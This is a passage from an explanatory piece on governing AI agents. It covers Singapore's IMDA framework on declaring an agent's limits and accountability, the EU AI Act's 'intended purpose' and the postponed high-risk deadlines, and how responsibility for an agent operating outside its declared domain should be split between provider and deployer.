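IMDA also recommends a review when performance worsens or the law changes, with the level of review matched to the risk. It gives refining the prompt as an example of a minor change that needs only a light review. A light review is too lenient for changes to any part of the prompt that states a limit. Uber's judge caught more out-of-scope messages after one revision of its written scope, so a careless revision could presumably make it catch fewer.

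Some changes are too gradual for anyone to report, so an approval should also have an expiry date, as in the profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks.

### Who declares the envelope and who answers for it

Under Singapore's framework, the organisation that deploys an agent declares the agent's limits and remains accountable for what it does. The current version (1.5, May 2026) recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and data to what the task needs, set procedures for it to follow, and prepare ways of taking it offline. It recommends access controls over prompt instructions.

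Under the framework, senior managers decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access, while product teams build and test the agents. People should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a shift manager at the shop may approve refunds of up to 100 euros, only someone more senior can let the agent refund 150 euros.

If an outside company supplies the agent, IMDA advises the deployer to define each side's obligations in the contract and to narrow the agent's use if the supplier cannot provide enough security or information about how the agent works. The guidance is voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* described the first version, released in January 2026, as nonbinding.

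The closest counterpart to an ODD in the EU's binding AI Act is a system's **intended purpose**. This is the use intended by the company that supplies the system (the provider), including "the specific context and conditions of use". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk and has to meet the Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems. Authorities look for it in instructions, technical documentation and advertising. Unlike a car's ODD, it does not have to be precise enough for software to detect when the system is operating outside it.

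The refund agent is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples of high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. But if the shop used the agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent might become high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a deployer that changes the intended purpose in this way can take on the provider's obligations. If the shop builds the agent itself, it may be the provider from the start.

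The EU has postponed the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The original date was 2 August 2027.

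One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

### Whether a declared domain shifts the blame

A provider could use a declared domain mainly to protect itself, by selling a general-purpose system, excluding risky uses in its terms of service, and blaming the customer when something goes wrong. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses to limit their exposure to the EU AI Act. The version of the article on CEE Legal Matters explains the argument in their favour, which is that making a use possible differs from intending it, so most of the responsibility should pass to the deployer. DJI reasoned similarly about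 drone pilots when it turned its no-fly zones into warnings.

Under the Commission's draft, an exclusion in the terms of service does not remove a use from a system's intended purpose if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and expects it to set a demanding standard. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), providers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a decision among several agents, because the draft treats the combination as one system.

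This answers only part of the objection. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. They also concern how a system is classified, not who pays for a particular loss. A provider may still satisfy them if it excludes a use consistently in all its documents, even if it does nothing technical to prevent that use.

It would be fairer to assign responsibility according to who can detect that the system has left its domain and who can stop it. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to do both, so the manufacturer can't just list the operating conditions in a manual. By the same standard, a company that sells the shop a refund agent for EU customers should build in a check of the delivery address, or at least let the shop add one. If the shop then switches the check off, the shop should be responsible for the refund to Zurich.
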